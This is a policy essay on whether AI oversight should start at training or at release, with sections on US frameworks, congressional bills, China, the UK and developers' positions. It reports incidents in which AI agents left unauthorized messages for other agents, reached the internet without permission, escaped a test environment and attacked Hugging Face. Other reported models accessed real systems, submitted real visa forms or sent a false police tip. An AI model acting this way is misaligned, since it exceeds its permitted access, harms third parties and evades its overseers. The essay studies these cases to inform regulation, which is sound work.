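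Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It also objects that a secret process would let a president favour one company over another. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* takes a similar view of the Anthropic shutdown, calling the result arbitrary and "post-hoc".

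The GPT-5.6 launch resembles licensing because OpenAI held back a finished model until officials agreed to its release, two weeks after the same government had shut down products from its competitor Anthropic. However, OpenAI was complying with a request, and no statute or order required it to wait. The Anthropic shutdown is also harder to interpret as a safety decision, because the company was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department over military use of its models.

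Publishing the framework would settle part of the dispute. CBS News reported that the administration finalized it in August but had not released it by September 10. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it and whether companies that join may still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent. But the secrecy is a serious defect, because developers cannot show that they met the conditions and outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied them evenly.

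### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a board committee receives the results. The accord covers training, but the information goes to auditors and directors, and companies do not have to tell the government about a training run. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

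A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The task force soon had to deal with an incident involving an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic told the government, and disclosed the episode publicly in October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The State Department processed none of the applications.

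The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) was first to report that the task force had adopted its charter on October 15. The charter gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

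These warnings could reach the government well before a model's release, since developers may discover problems during training or testing. But a training run in which nothing went wrong would produce no incident report. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the task force had since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

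### Bills in Congress

The 2025 and 2026 bills moved from testing before release towards testing before internal use. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have barred the release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed draft legislation that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They also led the original FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of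 the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Because that power depends on an emergency, it could apply to a model at any stage, but it would not by itself make the government aware of the model.

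By early December, three broader proposals were before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What the developer has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company, before internal or external deployment | Federal safety standards |
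| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A requirement to obtain approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, describing its aim as making companies show "they've done their homework" before systems go into wide use. The draft published two weeks later goes further, because the company's own engineers would also have to wait for an evaluation. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability or the inputs, such as computing power, used to develop them. CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on inputs without knowing about large training runs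 in advance, so the bill might lead to early notice even without explicitly requiring it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027. Even if the next Congress enacted the same text on its first day, most of the measures would not begin until July 2028. Democrats won both chambers in November, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that they will question developers about testing models before release. Hearings could produce some of this information sooner than a statute would.

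### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates the public launch of a model more tightly than any American state does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilize people to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this filing duty works as a licence, because officials test the model and the provider waits for their approval before launching it.

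The assessment deals mainly with the content of a model's answers. A technical standard from 2024 requires the provider to keep at least 2,000 test questions, covering topics such as political content, discrimination and commercial secrets. At least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without filing under these rules.

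In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by agreement with the leading developers. Levi and colleagues considered this a more established government role than the one under the American framework. The institute can test a model only when the developer provides access, and it cannot delay a launch.

Ministers have discussed binding rules but have not introduced them. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Until Parliament passes one, a developer can train and release a model in Britain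 without showing it to the institute.

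## The arguments over timing and who makes them

METR, a non-profit group that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argues that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, because a thief can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can act against its developer's wishes. METR therefore rejects the assumption behind rules that begin at release, that a model becomes dangerous mainly once customers can use it. Testing before sale works for cars and toys because the buyer, rather than the public, bears most of the risk. METR also considers training harder to undo than later steps. A company can withdraw a model from its customers or its own staff, but the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody is using them.

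Notice at the start of training can come months before a model is announced. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Anthropic had an early version of Mythos available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If the 69-day training run in the earlier example were followed immediately by six weeks of internal use, notice on the first day of training would give the government 111 days' warning of the announcement. By comparison, Trump's order gives officials at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it.

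### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when some of them escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-5.6 Sol's public launch for July 9, as Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported, and the worst of the attack came between July 10 and 12. Federal officials had just finished deciding whether OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 to the public, but no federal rule required the company to tell them about the research model.

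The trouble began during training. On May 12 an agent left an unauthorized message for other agents, and by May 26 agents had reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. The company's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly by then. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers a period that began on June 26, more than six weeks after the first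 message. Most of what outsiders know about the training phase therefore comes from OpenAI.

A notice before training would probably not have prevented the attack. It could have given officials the size and dates of the run and the company's plans for security and testing, but it could not have described behaviour that had not yet appeared. A duty to report unexpected behaviour during training would have been more likely to work, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack.

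The government would still have learned from the notice that the model existed. Under a rule triggered by release, it would never have been notified, because OpenAI did not plan a release. Officials could then have asked how the company would isolate the model during hacking tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents, and a regulator with a list of models in testing might have asked OpenAI about it sooner. But the wording of the law would have mattered here too, because the training in question was reinforcement learning, and a compute threshold that counts only pretraining could have missed it.

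Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause, a configuration error. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company's models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing before deployment. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four such cases. The earliest, in January, involved a version of Claude Opus 4.6 still in development, and the company did not find it until August. Notifying regulators of the training run would not have revealed the faulty connection. A duty to check test environments would have addressed the problem directly.

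The lesser failures that Anthropic disclosed in October came even longer after the start of training. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies, and Anthropic judged the impact minimal. At least one case involved a model that was already public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site in July, about nine months after its release and even longer after any notice of its training would have been given.

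METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents are strong evidence that supervision should begin before release, but they support duties covering tests and internal use more directly than they support a notice when training begins.

### Preparation, registration and licensing

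One reason Belfield gives for early notice is that governments need time to prepare, which holds even if the notice prevents no accidents. Evaluators could reserve staff for the week when training ends, and so might finish their tests sooner. Security agencies could help protect the computing cluster from spies during training. Officials could also compare the testing a company promised before the run with the testing it carried out.

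Belfield adds that governments caught by surprise may overreact. The June shutdown of Mythos is a reason to doubt that warning alone prevents this. Officials had known about the model since the spring but had no agreed procedure for responding.

Other researchers wanted notice to be part of a larger system. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and enforcement of the standards. They considered licences for deployment and possibly for development, but warned that licensing could entrench large companies. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and models can spread quickly once they exist. That uncertainty is enough to justify registration, but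 not a licence to train.

A newer proposal would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation put it forward in October 2026, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The disclosure would fill a gap in compute-based notices, which describe the size of the next training run but not how soon another might follow. This gap matters more than it did in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors.

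### Objections from developers and investors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He considered the debate about existential risk premature because AI systems could not then learn as well as a cat. Amodei now partly agrees about 2023. He thinks slowing down then would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that current models provide plenty to study. LeCun's argument about timing is therefore less convincing now. The difficulty of predicting what a training run will produce is still a good objection to requiring a licence to train, but not to requiring notice.

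In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google warned that overly broad disclosure rules could expose trade secrets, help competitors copy products and show adversaries how to get around safeguards. Belfield's solution is to file sensitive details in confidence, which should not raise the competition-law concerns that a private exchange between rivals might. Some of the secrets are also becoming harder to keep, since satellites can photograph the largest data centres and their power plants. An official file of training plans would still attract spies, so the government would have to protect it well.

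Google has since accepted scrutiny that is more intrusive in some ways. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government test powerful models before release. A company that can give officials a working model can probably trust them to know how much compute it expects to use. Google's objection is much stronger against publishing the notice than against filing it confidentially.

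Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that regulation favours large companies because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Thresholds address much of this concern, as the small estimated burden of Commerce's 2024 proposal showed. Informal arrangements may favour large firms more than a published form would. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting in August 2026 on the federal framework for testing before release, while smaller laboratories complained that the government was keeping the rules private. That framework was tied to release, so waiting until release does not by itself protect small companies.

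*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a January 2025 article, sets out the firm's broader position that prosecutors should punish fraud or hacking carried out with AI as they punish other fraud and hacking, and leave the builders of general tools alone. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state regulation of AI. The argument for punishing misuse works when a person chooses to misuse a model. But punishment would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the models chose their own target during a test and nobody had asked them to attack it.

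Open-source developers worry more specifically about being held responsible for what others do with their models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model, and the developer can neither supervise the changes nor recall the copies. Meta and the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that supports open models, opposed SB 1047 partly for this reason. That was a serious objection to safety duties and liability, but a notice before training would not cover what later users do. Notice would be especially valuable for open models, because the government cannot order a recall if the release turns out badly. Meta continued to resist broader duties in July 2025, when it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it.

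OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted back and forth. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules instead of the states. It showed GPT-5.6 to federal officials before launching it in 2026, but insisted that government control over access should not become permanent, as Notebookcheck reported. OpenAI later called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's lifecycle. The company sets those requirements for itself, and a regulator would not learn of a new training run from them.

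### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic has changed its position more than any other major developer. In July 2024 it asked Senator Wiener to amend SB 1047 to remove most enforcement before harm occurs. It argued that companies were still learning which precautions worked, so the state should hold them responsible for actual catastrophes and rely on that threat to make them careful. Legislators narrowed the Attorney General's powers, and in August Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

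In 2025 the company began advocating mandatory transparency. It proposed that large developers publish their safety frameworks and release a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, with each new model. That September it endorsed SB 53. The frameworks would cover decisions made during development, but developers would publish most information about a particular model at release.

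By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough, as its *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Independent evaluators would review the developers' risk assessments, and the government would have some means to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models.

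Several of these duties would apply before release. Developers would have to secure their training systems as well as the finished weights. Every six months they would publish a risk report that also covered any internal model substantially riskier than those they offered to customers. But the framework does not recommend notice before training. A model that a company began using internally just after one report might not appear in the next for almost six months. The framework also proposes a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, but its definition of these is close to California's and so might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either.

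In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

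Amodei (2026) went considerably further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes and answers them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

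The passage does not require the company to send the government the risk assessment it must make when training begins. But an agency cannot block a training run it does not know about, so it would need a notice or some other source of information to use its blocking power. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators, independent staff who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They could learn of a run without a formal filing and, if they were free to do so, tell the government.

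Amodei's view of liability has also changed. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to rely mainly on the threat of liability after a catastrophe. In the November essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety and asks for regulation as well.

Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the risk assessments and the power to block training, but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing risk is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with high uncertainty. A cap, like the SAFE AI Act's limits on inputs, would depend on early information.

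### What polls have asked

Polls show broad support for regulation but give little evidence about when people think it should begin. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 American adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The question mentioned development but did not distinguish training from release, or a duty to notify regulators from a stricter duty.

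The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about development more directly. In its survey of 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That suggests support for intervening before release, at least for systems more powerful than those available at the time. But halting development until AI is proven safe goes much further than requiring a notice, and the survey does not show whether respondents would consider a notice alone worthwhile.
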